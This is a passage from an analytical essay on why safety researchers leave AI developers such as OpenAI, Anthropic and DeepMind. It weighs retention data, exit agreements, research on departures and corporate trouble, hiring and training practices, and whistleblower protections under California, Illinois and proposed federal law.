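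These hires came after the 2024 exits, so experienced researchers were still willing to join a company that Leike and Kokotajlo had publicly criticised. They may have disagreed with the criticism, or have thought they could do most good at a company with problems, since Hirschman's argument for staying in a troubled organisation can also apply to joining one.

Newspapers seldom cover such arrivals. Korbak, Balesni and Wang became widely known only when OpenAI dismissed them, and the details of their earlier careers come from their own letter. A record compiled from news reports alone would probably show more people leaving safety work at a developer than joining it, even if the numbers were equal.

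### Sorting the stated reasons

The table sorts the main departures of safety staff by the reason the person or employer gave. Where neither gave a reason, it shows the circumstances.

| Date | Who left | Employer | Reason or circumstances |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020–21 | Amodei and the other founders of Anthropic | OpenAI | Disagreement |
| April 2024 | Aschenbrenner, Izmailov | OpenAI | Dismissal over an alleged leak |
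| April 2024 | Kokotajlo | OpenAI | Disagreement |
| May 2024 | Sutskever | OpenAI | Personal project |
| May 2024 | Leike | OpenAI | Disagreement |
| August 2024 | Schulman | OpenAI | Different work at a rival |
| October 2024 | Brundage | OpenAI | Independence, some disagreement |
| Late 2024 | Campbell | OpenAI | Reorganisation, a colleague's exit |
| January 2026 | Vallone | OpenAI | Move to a rival |
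| February 2026 | Sharma | Anthropic | Personal, some disagreement |
| July 2026 | Heidecke | OpenAI | Reorganisation |
| October 2026 | Korbak, Wang, Balesni | OpenAI | Dismissal, reasons disputed |
| October 2026 | Robinson | OpenAI | Disagreement |

Disagreement is the most common entry in the table, but it may be overrepresented because people who leave in protest have the most reason to publish an explanation. Some entries could go in more than one category. Leike, for example, disagreed with OpenAI's leaders, but he joined Anthropic, a rival, within two weeks and might have stayed longer without its offer. Nobody in the table cited higher pay, but people rarely do in a farewell post, so the table probably understates how much money matters.

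Financial pressure can also affect which former employees speak publicly. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company, and threatened to take back the shares of those who refused. Kokotajlo refused, although he believed his shares made up about 85% of his family's wealth. After the news site Vox reported this, OpenAI said it would not take back anyone's shares and released most former employees from the agreements. People who left quietly before then may still have had many complaints about the company.

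爱范儿 reports that some readers of Robinson's essay wanted people who leave an AI company for reasons of conscience to disclose how many shares they held and how many they had already sold. These readers suspected that acting on principle is easy for people who no longer need a salary. But financial security could make a resignation more honest, since a rich employee can afford to act on a belief that a poorer colleague has to keep quiet about.

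### Retention and headcount

The best-known retention figures come from SignalFire, a venture capital firm that tracks the careers of technology workers. In its 2025 talent report, the firm estimated that 80% of Anthropic's employees were still there two years after joining, compared with 78% at Google DeepMind and 67% at OpenAI. If people leave at a steady rate, these figures imply that Anthropic lost about 11% of its recruits a year, DeepMind 12% and OpenAI 18%.

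SignalFire counted employees of all kinds, so its figures can't show whether safety staff left faster than their colleagues. The figures also don't distinguish resignations from dismissals, and they depend on public career profiles, which people may forget to update. SignalFire uses its talent data to find companies to invest in and to help them recruit.

The sample for Anthropic must also have been small. Anyone who had completed two years there by the spring of 2025 had joined by the spring of 2023, and the company still had only about 300 employees in December 2023. If 200 people qualified, the gap between Anthropic and DeepMind would amount to four people. OpenAI's lower figure is harder to attribute to chance.

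SignalFire also found that engineers were eight times as likely to move from OpenAI to Anthropic as the reverse. For DeepMind, the ratio was nearly eleven to one. If these ratios compare the numbers of people who moved, they partly reflect company size, because a larger company has more employees to lose. Leike, Schulman and Vallone all moved from OpenAI to Anthropic. But the ratios cover engineers in general, who may have wanted Anthropic's shares as much as its approach to safety.

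Headcounts of safety staff are much scarcer. In the same month as Kokotajlo's estimate, Rohin Shah and two colleagues at DeepMind wrote that their AGI safety and alignment team had grown by 39% in 2023 and by another 37% so far in 2024. That is a total increase of about 90%, during a period when, by Kokotajlo's estimate, the equivalent group at OpenAI had roughly halved. The two sources had opposite incentives, since Kokotajlo was criticising a former employer and Shah's team wanted to attract recruits. But their figures are compatible, and they suggest that OpenAI's losses were not part of a general decline in AGI safety work.

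No comparable count exists for later dates. An outsider can name the safety staff who left OpenAI in 2026 but can't say what share of the company's safety staff they made up. If reporters identify 12 safety staff who left a developer in a year, the developer may have lost 40% of a group of 30 or 6% of a group of 200. It may also have hired 50 others that year without any press coverage.

Reorganisations make even a careful count of safety staff hard to interpret. When OpenAI split up its Preparedness team, the team's headcount fell to zero, although nobody appears to have lost a job. Counting job titles would show a large loss, while counting people who still assess biological or cyber risks might show none, even if those people now spent half their time on other work.

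## Can an outsider read a wave of departures as a warning?

When half of a safety team leaves, an outsider may wonder whether the company still intends to keep its promises. Some of the team would have left anyway, so the outsider needs to know the *base rate of exit*, the share of comparable staff who leave in a given period for ordinary reasons. If a much larger share of the team left, the company's commitment could be weakening, but the departures could also have another cause, such as a better offer from a rival.

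### Was the 2024 wave unusual?

Kokotajlo estimated that departures in 2024 had cut OpenAI's AGI safety staff from about 30 to about 16. Goldman (2024) published the estimate that August in *Exodus at OpenAI*, so the departures took at most eight months.

SignalFire's two-year retention figure of 67% for OpenAI gives a rough base rate. It implies that about 18% of staff leave each year, or 12.5% in eight months. Out of 30 people, fewer than four should have gone, but 14 did. If each person independently had a 12.5% chance of leaving, the probability of losing at least 14 would be

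Σ C(30, k) × 0.125ᵏ × 0.875³⁰⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.0000046

where the sum runs from k = 14 to 30 and C(30, k) is the number of ways to choose k people from 30. That is between four and five chances in a million.

This figure greatly overstates the case, partly because of the base rate. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic*, describes the 67% as the retention rate for employees hired over the previous two years. If that means 67% of everyone hired in the period was still there at the end of it, the average recruit had only about a year in which to leave, so OpenAI was losing nearly a third of its recruits a year. At that rate, we would expect about seven of the 30 to have left.

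Colleagues also leave together. Suppose the 30 people formed ten groups of three, and each group either stayed or left as a unit. The expected number of leavers would be the same, but the firm would lose 15 people if only five groups left.

| Assumption | Expected leavers | Chance of 14 or more |
|---|---|---|
| 18% leave a year, independently | 3.7 | 0.0005% |
| 33% leave a year, independently | 7.0 | 0.4% |
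| 18% leave a year, in groups of three | 3.7 | 0.4% |
| 33% leave a year, in groups of three | 7.0 | 6% |

Real friendships don't bind people this tightly, but OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team in May 2024, which gave the team's members another reason to move at the same time. Kokotajlo told Goldman that some of those who remained had moved to other teams, where they could do similar work. Others may have left because their jobs had changed.

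The group also attracted attention because it had shrunk. A team of 30 that lost four people would not have prompted interviews. If outsiders would have noticed the same loss in any of 20 similar teams, and each team had a 0.4% chance of it, the chance that at least one team would suffer it is about 9%.

OpenAI's departures were still probably above the base rate, since 14 is twice the higher of the two expected numbers. The company's other researchers in the same months would be a better comparison, because they had similar skills and received similar offers, but nobody has published that comparison.

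### How much should a wave change an outsider's mind?

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, can help an outsider judge why people left. The numbers below are illustrative, because nobody has measured the real ones.

Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 30% chance that a developer's commitment to safety is weakening. Suppose also that a wave of departures has a 50% chance of happening if the commitment is weakening and a 20% chance if it isn't. Out of 100 such developers, 30 would have a weakening commitment, and 15 of those would have a wave. Of the other 70, 14 would also have one. Seeing a wave would therefore raise the outsider's estimate from 30% to about 52%, because 15 of the 29 developers with a wave would have a weakening commitment.

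The *likelihood ratio* is how much more probable a piece of evidence is if a hypothesis is true than if it is false. Here it is 50% divided by 20%, or 2.5. The two chances affect the answer only through their ratio, so 5% and 2% would also give 52%.

The evidence is stronger if some leavers gave up money so that they could criticise the company, as Kokotajlo was prepared to do. Someone who is moving for a better salary has little reason to risk shares worth more than the raise. Suppose that a wave with such a sacrifice has a 20% chance of happening if the commitment is weakening and a 2% chance if it isn't. The likelihood ratio is 10, and the outsider's 30% rises to 81%. (These chances already cover the wave as well as the sacrifice, so the outsider should not also apply the ratio of 2.5.)

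Rival offers make an ordinary wave of departures less informative, because a head count doesn't distinguish people who leave in protest from people who follow a colleague to a new firm. Nolan reported in 2025 that some of OpenAI's top researchers could earn more than $10 million a year. OpenAI reportedly offered bonuses of more than $2 million and extra shares worth $20 million or more to keep people from joining Sutskever's new company. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, reportedly recruited 20 of its staff to her start-up before announcing it.

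Share sales also make departures harder to interpret. *AI liquidity* (Wilson, 2026) reports that staff at OpenAI and Anthropic have cashed out $14 billion. Some people may stay at a company only until they can sell, then leave whatever they think of its promises. Someone who has already sold shares for millions also risks less by speaking out, so doing so is weaker evidence of how strongly they feel. The table shows how much these explanations could change the answer.

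| What the outsider sees | Chance if weakening | Chance if not | Likelihood ratio | Revised probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No wave | 50% | 80% | 0.6 | 21% |
| A wave | 50% | 20% | 2.5 | 52% |
| A wave amid rival offers or share sales | 60% | 40% | 1.5 | 39% |
| A wave in which leavers give up money to speak | 20% | 2% | 10 | 81% |
| The same, after leavers have sold many shares | 30% | 6% | 5 | 68% |

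The outsider's starting estimate also matters. Someone who began at 10% would reach only 22% after an ordinary wave of departures and 53% after one with a sacrifice. People with different starting estimates could therefore disagree about the company even if they interpreted the departures the same way.

### Agreements not to criticise

The table applies only if people who leave are free to explain why. Until May 2024, many who left OpenAI were not, because of the exit agreement that Kokotajlo refused to sign. According to the Vox report that Willison (2024) quotes, the agreement banned them for life from criticising the company, and even admitting that it existed was a breach. People could lose shares that were probably worth millions of dollars.

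A later Vox report, quoted by Hasnain, described a letter that gave departing staff 60 days to sign a release if they wanted to keep their shares. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, had signed the letter, but he told employees that the provision dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it only about a month earlier. Altman had reportedly signed documents with similar terms, which, as Gizmodo pointed out, made it harder to believe that senior executives hadn't known.

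OpenAI released former employees from the agreement except where the promise not to criticise was mutual, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). Mutual promises probably came from negotiated exits, so they may cover senior people whom outsiders particularly want to hear from. OpenAI said it had never carried out its threat to cancel shares, but people who believed the threat would still have kept quiet.

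Such terms make silence very weak evidence that a commitment is sound. Suppose 40% of leavers would criticise a company whose commitment was weakening, and 10% would criticise one whose commitment was sound. An outsider who first put the chance of weakening at 30% could lower it to below 1% after ten people left without criticising the company, provided the ten decided independently. If an exit agreement silenced nine in ten critics, only 4% of leavers would speak out if the commitment was weakening, and 1% if it was sound. Ten silent departures would then be likely in either case, and the outsider could lower the estimate only to 24%. Few of the quiet exits from OpenAI between 2019 and May 2024 should therefore reassure anyone.

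Google DeepMind's contracts also bar staff from criticising the company, even after they leave. The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks*, which relays November 2026 reporting by *The Washington Post*, describes a petition by researchers to remove the clause. Google said it did not plan to enforce the clause against former staff and had begun to drop it from new contracts, but had not changed the old ones. One employee replied that if the clause was unenforceable, its purpose was "to basically intimidate people".

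The clause may be one reason why fewer people have left DeepMind than OpenAI in public protest, so the difference is poor evidence that DeepMind's staff are happier. Some still speak out. Kanchwala reported in *'AI Has The Potential To Kill Us All'* that two DeepMind researchers, Bilal Chughtai and Josh Engels, resigned in September 2026 and warned publicly about the pace of AI development.

### Who gets heard

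News of Chughtai's and Engels's resignations came within about a week of Jacob Coxon's widely read post about leaving Anthropic. *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the post, together with calls from AI companies' chief executives for a slowdown, set off a surge of public interest in AI risk. Chughtai and Engels may have decided to leave long before. But when the public is interested, people who leave have more reason to explain why, and newspapers have more reason to cover their departures. If ten people leave each quarter and the press names six of them instead of two, the visible count triples although nothing has changed inside the companies.

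The attention is also uneven. Nolan wrote in September 2026 that, until Coxon resigned, departing researchers had aimed most of their public criticism at OpenAI, while Anthropic had largely escaped it. Articles that group many leavers together can make them seem more united than they were. *为什么顶尖的AI研究员，开始纷纷叛逃自己所在的公司？*, a Chinese commentary (不懂经, 2026), recounts *New York Magazine*'s interviews with eight people who had left OpenAI, Anthropic or DeepMind. They had left in different years. Some feared that people would lose control of AI, some objected to military work, and some thought they could study unemployment better from outside.

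People who leave a firm have interests of their own. Former employees have founded AVERI, an organisation for independent audits of AI companies, and it stands to gain if the public distrusts the companies' own tests. Their criticism may still be true, since people who distrusted those tests would be the most likely to found such an organisation. Outsiders can rarely check who is right. After OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October, Nolan (2026) observed in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* that AI companies alone decide what the public learns about their safety incidents.

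It is harder to learn what the people who stay think, and their opinions may partly reflect where they work. Kokotajlo told Goldman that the views people at a company consider reasonable depend on what the majority thinks and on everyone's incentives. Some do speak publicly, though. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter calling for tools to slow automated AI development. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, responded to Coxon's resignation by putting the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic team, wrote that more senior employees were more worried. Political donations are another clue. Pho and Waldron (2026), in *OpenAI workers ditched their boss' politics for Anthropic's*, found that OpenAI's workers had donated in line with Anthropic's politics rather than their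 own leaders'.

If many of the people who stay are also frightened of AI, fear does not explain why others leave. A resignation letter about the dangers of AI therefore gives an outsider little evidence about whether the company has weakened a commitment. A specific complaint about the company, such as Leike's about the computing power OpenAI had promised his team, is stronger evidence.

### Surprise resignations from boards

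Researchers have tested whether departures predict trouble in ordinary companies, where they can count both kinds of event. *Do independent director departures predict future bad events?* (Fahlenbrach, Low and Stulz, 2015) covers independent directors, who sit on a company's board but don't work for it, at 2,282 American firms from 1999 to 2010. The sample includes 7,154 departures.

Most departures were routine, so the researchers first built a model of how long each director would normally stay. It used facts about the director, such as age, other jobs and meeting attendance, and about the firm, such as recent profits and whether the chief executive had just left. Being 70 or older had by far the largest effect, more than tripling the rate of departure. The researchers called a departure a surprise if the director's estimated chance of staying another year had been above 75%. About 30%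 of departures were surprises.

Firms had more trouble in the year after a surprise departure, while expected departures did not predict trouble. After a surprise departure, the chance that a firm would have to correct its accounts because of irregularities rose by about a quarter, from 1.6%, and the chance of a shareholder lawsuit alleging fraud rose by almost as much, from 3.8%. When the researchers combined these events with badly received takeovers and sudden falls in the share price, the chance of at least one rose by about 3 percentage points, from an average of 18.8%.

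The directors might have left because they saw trouble coming, or their leaving might have caused it. To find out which, Fahlenbrach and colleagues looked at 124 directors who died, since a death removes a director regardless of what he or she expected. If losing a director caused the trouble, it should have followed these deaths too. In general it didn't, although the researchers could not rule out an effect on sudden falls in the share price. They concluded that directors mostly leave because they anticipate trouble. With only 124 deaths the estimates are imprecise, so this conclusion is less certain than the link between departures and later trouble.

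The directors themselves gave almost no warning. In a smaller sample with clear announcement dates, only two of the directors who left unexpectedly cited a disagreement with management. Most gave no reason or a personal one, such as having too many commitments.

A rise from 18.8% to about 22% is small, corresponding to a likelihood ratio of roughly 1.2. If a wave of AI safety exits were only as informative as one surprise resignation from a board, an outsider who began at 30% should move to about 34%, well short of 52%. Reaching a ratio of 2.5 would take five independent signals of that strength. More people leave when a team loses half its members than when one director resigns, but team members talk to one another, so their departures aren't independent signals.

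### Employees and share prices

Ordinary employees also seem to know things that investors don't. Agrawal, Hacamo and Hu (2020), in *Information Dispersion Across Employees and Stock Returns*, used LinkedIn CVs to work out when people had joined and left about 1,000 of the largest listed American companies. They then calculated each company's monthly net outflow, which is the number of leavers minus joiners, divided by the number of staff at the start of the month.

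An investor who bought shares in companies with low net outflows and bet against those with high ones would have earned an extra 0.42% a month, or about 5% a year, after the usual adjustments for risk. In the three years after a company first listed its shares, when outsiders know least about it, the extra return was about 1.1% a month. Departures predicted returns better than arrivals did. The movements of engineers, scientists and middle managers were highly informative, while those of other staff were less so.

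Companies with high staff outflows later had higher operating costs and lower profits, but not lower sales. This suggests that employees notice operational problems. Professional analysts overestimated the profits of companies that were losing staff, so they seem to have missed the warning.

Executives' own share dealing did not fit the explanation that they had foreseen the bad results and cut staff. Workers who answered a survey also said that their employer's prospects had generally mattered more than family considerations when they changed jobs. The pattern was stronger at companies where replacing people was relatively cheap, the opposite of what we would expect if the expense of replacing them explained the lower profits.

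*Information of employee decisions and stock returns in the Korean stock market* (Bae and Kang, 2023) found a similar link in South Korean pension records, which don't depend on employees updating their LinkedIn profiles. Departures again accounted for most of the effect.

Both bodies of research measure harm to shareholders, so neither applies directly to AI safety staff. A company can break a promise and become more profitable. If the camera firm began selling to armies and its believers left, its share price might well rise. An outsider tracking net outflow would also have had no warning about OpenAI in 2024. The company more than doubled its staff in a year, so it would have looked very promising on Agrawal and colleagues' measure while its AGI safety staff were halving.

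Directors also have different motives from safety researchers. A director who leaves quietly before a scandal protects their reputation and avoids extra work. A safety researcher can gain a reputation by leaving publicly, but may also suffer professionally. An outsider can still apply the same method to researchers, by working out which departures were predictable and checking what happened after the others.

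### Should exits count as a warning?

Safety staff are well placed to see a commitment weaken because they judge the doubtful cases. Most knew about the dangers of AI before they joined, and 不懂经 argues that the eight people in *New York Magazine* lost trust in the companies and their leaders. If so, an outsider can learn something about the companies from their departures that their fear of AI would not reveal. The directors and employees in the financial studies likewise left before outsiders understood the problem.

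Rival offers can't easily explain everything that happened at OpenAI in 2024 either. DeepMind's comparable team grew while recruiting from the same small pool of researchers and facing the same rivals. Some of those who left OpenAI also risked a lot of money to speak out.

Departures have a mixed record of predicting what AI companies do. OpenAI lost many of its early safety researchers and still shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. Anthropic's founders were still there when it gave up its promise to pause, and an outsider watching for a wave of protest resignations would have had little warning. Two cases can't settle the matter, but they show that watching departures can both raise false alarms and miss real changes.

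People who leave a company may also disagree with it about what a commitment requires. Goldman reports that in 2024 prominent researchers such as Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun thought the AI safety community exaggerated the danger to humanity. A company that adopted this view might lose many of its AGI safety staff while sincerely believing it was as careful as ever. The change would still be a loss to anyone who had relied on the original promise.

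On this evidence, a wave of departures justifies asking a company specific questions, but it is weak grounds for concluding that the company has abandoned a promise. One detailed accusation from a person who risked money to make it should carry more weight than a dozen unexplained exits. Direct evidence, where it exists, should usually count for more than either. For example, OpenAI's decision to dissolve its Superalignment team was public, and anyone who wanted to know whether the company still supported that work could start with that decision.

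### What data would decide it

Better data could turn the illustrative numbers into real ones:

- How many safety staff each developer has every quarter, with arrivals, resignations, dismissals and internal moves counted separately. In August 2026, for example, Google moved a 90-person AI responsibility team out of DeepMind and into its global affairs division, which raised fears for the team's independence, according to Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*.
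- The same figures for other researchers of similar experience and pay, which would supply a proper base rate.
- Where leavers went, what rivals had offered them, and when staff could sell shares.
- The wording of exit agreements and the number of people still subject to them.
- Anonymous surveys of the staff who remain, repeated over time. Huang, Li and Markov (2019), in *What Do Employees Know?*, found that the outlook employees posted on a social media platform predicted bad news about their firms more strongly than good news.
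- A record of which commitments each developer kept, compiled by people who don't know who has left.

Developers could publish the staffing figures without revealing technical secrets, and outsiders could collect some of the remaining data from public career profiles, as Agrawal and colleagues did. The shortage of companies would be harder to overcome. Fahlenbrach and colleagues used more than 14,000 annual observations of firms to find a difference of 3 percentage points. Five AI developers followed for ten years would provide 50 observations, enough to detect only a very large effect.

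## Can a firm hire and keep people so that a commitment lasts?

A firm's managers decide whom to hire, how to train and pay them, and what happens to people who object, while outsiders can only watch who joins and leaves. The best-known evidence on whether these decisions can keep an organisation committed to a purpose that competes with profit comes from two lenders in Bolivia.

### Two lenders in Bolivia

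*Microfinance* lenders make small loans to people whom ordinary banks turn away. Many began as charities, but a commercial lender has to cover its costs, and a large loan to a shopkeeper takes little more work than a tiny one to a street trader. This gives the lender a constant incentive to stop serving its poorest customers. Battilana and Dorado (2010), in *Building Sustainable Hybrid Organizations*, compared two pioneers of commercial microfinance, BancoSol and Caja Los Andes.

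BancoSol grew out of a nonprofit that could not keep up with demand for its loans, and became a regulated bank in 1992. It needed to understand both poor customers and banking, so it hired experienced social workers and bankers. Its first chief executive, Francisco Otero, hoped to turn the social workers into bankers and the bankers into social workers. Instead, the two groups came to resent each other and fought so much that the bank could hardly operate.

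Los Andes opened three years later and learned from BancoSol's trouble. It hired graduates with almost no work experience and trained them as loan officers who would care about both the customers and the accounts. This slowed its growth at first but proved more sustainable, and BancoSol later adopted a similar approach.

Battilana and Dorado conclude that such a lender needs an identity that all its staff share, and that hiring and socialisation are the crucial early means of creating one. They also found limits to how far either can reduce the tension between the lender's two purposes. Los Andes chose people without settled professional habits, rather than people who already held its values, and relied on training to supply those values. Its success is therefore better evidence for socialisation than for Schneider's kind of sorting.

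Los Andes and BancoSol differed in their lending methods as well as their hiring. According to *Lending Technologies, Competition, and Consolidation in the Market for Microfinance in Bolivia* (2003), Los Andes screened each borrower for an individual contract, while BancoSol was known for lending to groups whose members guaranteed each other's debts. Loan officers at the two firms therefore did different jobs. *Banco Solidario SA*, a Spanish-language case study, attributes BancoSol's decline by the middle of 2000 to external and internal causes. The bank later recovered, and in 2004 it was rated the best institution in Bolivia's financial system.

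A firm can have little conflict among its staff and still fail to keep a commitment. BancoSol's average loan grew after it became a bank, but in those early years it still lent small sums to very small businesses. Los Andes later joined the ProCredit banking group, turned towards small and medium-sized firms, and was sold to a larger Bolivian bank in 2016. Its hiring may have united its staff, but new owners could still change whom it served.

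### Screening for values

The most obvious measure is to hire people who already believe in the commitment. AI developers try to do this. In advertisements for safety jobs, OpenAI has asked for people who agree with its charter, and Anthropic has asked for people who care about the effects of their work on society. But applicants can also learn what to say from these advertisements.

Suppose that 30% of the camera firm's applicants are believers, and that its interviewers pass 90% of believers and 30% of the rest. Believers will make up 56% of those who pass. If applicants learn the right answers from one another, and 70% of the non-believers now pass, that share drops to 36%. In the fast-growing firm described earlier, where believers leave faster than their colleagues, the long-run share of believers would be 52% if the answers stayed secret and 32% if they spread. With no screening it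 would be 27%, so the interview is barely worth holding once applicants have learned how to pass it.

Interviewers may also be poor judges, as the uneven fit of newcomers in Srivastava and colleagues' study suggests. An interviewer could ask what candidates have done instead of what they believe, or give them a doubtful order along with a sales target and see whether they ask who the buyer is. But candidates know that someone is watching them in an interview, and nobody is watching in the doubtful cases that matter most.

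A better screen makes the job unattractive to people who only pretend to share the firm's commitment, as low pay does in Besley and Ghatak's model. But low pay also shuts out people who do share it but have debts or a family to support. At an AI developer it may not work at all, since an applicant with no interest in safety would take a modest salary if it came with shares that might make them rich.

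### Training

Training is useful to study because a firm can assign it at random. *The Effects of a Short-Term Corporate Social Impact Activity on Employee Turnover* (Portocarrero and Burbano, 2024) reports such an experiment at a large bank in Peru. All new employees attended two standard days of induction, and a random subset also spent a day on a social project. A year later, those who had worked on the project were 50% less likely to have left, according to Columbia Business School.

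That is a large effect for a single day, and random assignment rules out the explanation that the bank sent its keenest recruits. But the experiment didn't measure what people valued, only whether they stayed. A pleasant day with new colleagues might keep people at a bank without making them care more about anything the bank has promised.

Lower turnover would help a commitment only a little in a firm that is growing fast. In the earlier example, 60% of staff and 30% of new hires are believers, and everyone leaves at the same rate. If the firm isn't growing, halving that rate from 10% to 5% would leave believers with 58.5% of the workforce after a year instead of 57%. If the firm is growing by half, they would have 49% instead of 48%. Training would have to change minds to preserve the believers' share, and the evidence that it does is mostly about habits such as how people write emails.

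### Pay and shares

Los Andes tied its loan officers' pay to the quality of their loans as well as the number, so that they would not increase lending at customers' expense. Whether this works depends on how the firm measures quality. If it measures prompt repayment, officers can earn the bonus most safely by lending to people who are less poor.

AI developers pay much of their staff's income in shares, which usually *vest*, or become the employee's own, over several years. Vesting gives people a reason to stay whether or not they still believe in a commitment. For the camera firm's engineer in the earlier example, a move to a more scrupulous rival was worth $10,000 a year. If leaving also means losing $30,000 of unvested shares, the engineer needs three years at the rival to make up the loss, so they may well stay and keep quiet.

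Shares also give staff a stake in the profits that a commitment reduces. An engineer with a lot of stock in a camera firm would lose money whenever the firm refused to sell to an army.

A private company has a further hold on its staff, as Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) point out in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*. Its shares are hard to sell except in sales that the company organises, so employees may need its goodwill to cash in even vested shares. The vested equity that Kokotajlo risked at OpenAI was worth nearly $2 million.

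A firm that wanted believers to be able to object could let shares vest early, give up any power to cancel them, and let former employees sell on the same terms as current ones. OpenAI has done some of this. It withdrew its threat to cancel shares and, *The Wall Street Journal* reported in December 2025, stopped making new staff wait six months for their first ones. But these terms also make it easier to leave, and any share terms that keep believers at a firm will also make them afraid to speak.

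### Promotion and authority

A firm can hire people who share its commitment and then promote people who don't. Ashraf, Bandiera and Delfino (2020), in *The Distinctive Values of Bankers*, compared the values of employees at a multinational bank with those of the countries they lived in. Employees at the bottom of the hierarchy held values similar to their society's, and the difference was largest at the top. The values that set the top apart were also the ones most closely linked to performance and potential for promotion. The bank may have promoted people with those values, or people may have acquired them as they rose. In either case, an outsider who met only junior staff would misjudge the values of the people who made the decisions.

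If the camera firm promoted people based on sales, its senior posts would slowly fill with people who had asked few questions. Managers could give clerks credit for refusing orders, but then ambitious clerks would turn away harmless buyers, such as people who count deer.

A firm can also put believers in posts with authority. Suppose a clerk, an engineer and a technician handle each order, and any believer among them will question a doubtful one. If 27% of staff are believers and the firm assigns people at random, about 61% of doubtful orders will reach at least one believer. If every order needs the signature of one official who believes in the promise, every doubtful order will reach a believer. The firm can therefore protect a commitment with far fewer believers than it would need if it assigned staff at random.

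The protection is only as secure as the official's job, because managers who want to sell to armies now need to replace only one person instead of hundreds. The official also needs real authority, which George Ball lacked as devil's advocate during the Vietnam War. A veto is better than a right to be heard because managers have to override it openly, which gives a believer in that job something definite to report.

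### Objecting without leaving

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that AI companies know a great deal about the dangers of their systems that governments and the public don't, that confidentiality agreements stop staff from revealing it, and that ordinary whistleblower laws don't help because many of the dangers are still legal. All four signatories who still worked at OpenAI were anonymous.

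The letter asked companies to accept four principles:

- They should not ban criticism about risks, or punish it by withholding money that people have already earned.
- They should provide an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
- They should allow staff to raise concerns in public too, as long as trade secrets stay protected.
- They should not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

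The fourth principle is the most contentious, because it leaves the employee to judge when the other channels have failed. The signatories accepted that once an adequate anonymous process existed, people should use it first. All four principles were voluntary, so a company that adopted them could later drop them.

California turned part of this into law in September 2025. *California SB 53* (2025) forbids developers of the most powerful models to silence or punish *covered employees*, whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. These employees may report a catastrophic danger to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a covered colleague with the power to investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, send anyone who reports through it monthly updates on their response, and pass reports to directors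 every quarter.

The act also shifts the burden of proof. If an employee shows that a protected report probably contributed to a dismissal, the developer must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed the person anyway. This could matter a good deal when the reason for a dismissal is disputed. Sayidali and colleagues describe a safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The company said it dismissed her for sex discrimination against a male colleague, which she denies, and outsiders can't tell who is right.

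But she might not have been able to use the act, because it sets a high threshold. A danger counts as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, and only if it involves certain causes, such as help with a biological weapon or a model escaping control. In *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, the Institute for Law & AI lists other gaps:

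- The act excludes contractors, although developers often use them to test models.
- It does not explicitly protect disclosure to the public, even in an emergency.
- The state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000, which is trivial for a developer with revenue above $500 million, although an employee can also sue.
- A company may be able to work out who sent an anonymous report, particularly if few people can use the channel.

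The protected recipients also do not include outside evaluators such as METR, so the provision would not clearly have covered the communications that preceded one of OpenAI's October 2026 dismissals. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, argues that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted.

The act helps enforce written commitments even when the danger from breaking them is below its threshold. A large developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and can be fined up to $1 million for breaking it. California's general labour law protects any employee who reports a breach of the law to the government, not only those covered by the act. It therefore protects an engineer who reports that the company secretly skipped a test required by its own framework, however small the danger.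 But the company may change the framework if it publishes a justification, so an employee who objects to an open revision, like the one that ended Anthropic's promise to pause, has no breach to report.

### Protections outside California

New York's AI safety law has no whistleblower provisions, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), but METR (2026) lists such protections among the features of the California, New York, Illinois and European rules taken together. This omission may matter little in practice, because New York's general employment law already covers contractors and protects people who report a substantial danger to public health or safety, even if the danger breaks no law and threatens only one person. An engineer in New York may be freer to report a moderate danger than an engineer in San Francisco.

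Illinois passed its own act, SB 315, in July 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 and also requires independent safety audits (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026). Like California's act, it requires an anonymous channel, with monthly updates and quarterly summaries for directors, although Davis Wright Tremaine presents these as an advance on California. The audits may matter more to a worried employee, because they give someone outside the firm a reason to ask questions.

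No federal statute protects private-sector AI staff who report a danger that breaks no law. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would protect reports of any "substantial and specific" danger to public safety, public health or national security, without a threshold of 50 casualties. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* reports that 22 groups backed it. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed an amendment to the annual defence bill containing a version of the act that includes contractors. The amendment was still a proposal in August, when Sayidali and colleagues reviewed it.

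Sayidali and colleagues support the bill but think it would apply too late. It would stop a company from enforcing a secrecy agreement against a whistleblower, but the company could still write one, and employees who don't know it is unenforceable will obey it. American financial regulators solved this by making it an offence to impose such an agreement, and one firm paid an $18 million penalty. Sayidali and colleagues also want the law to protect unpaid outside testers and to list cancelling shares as a form of retaliation.

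These laws all protect people who report danger. An employee who thinks the camera firm should not supply armies has no such danger to report, because the sale is legal and the cameras work. For most commitments, the freedom of an employee who believes in them to object still depends on the employer.

### When the commitment should change

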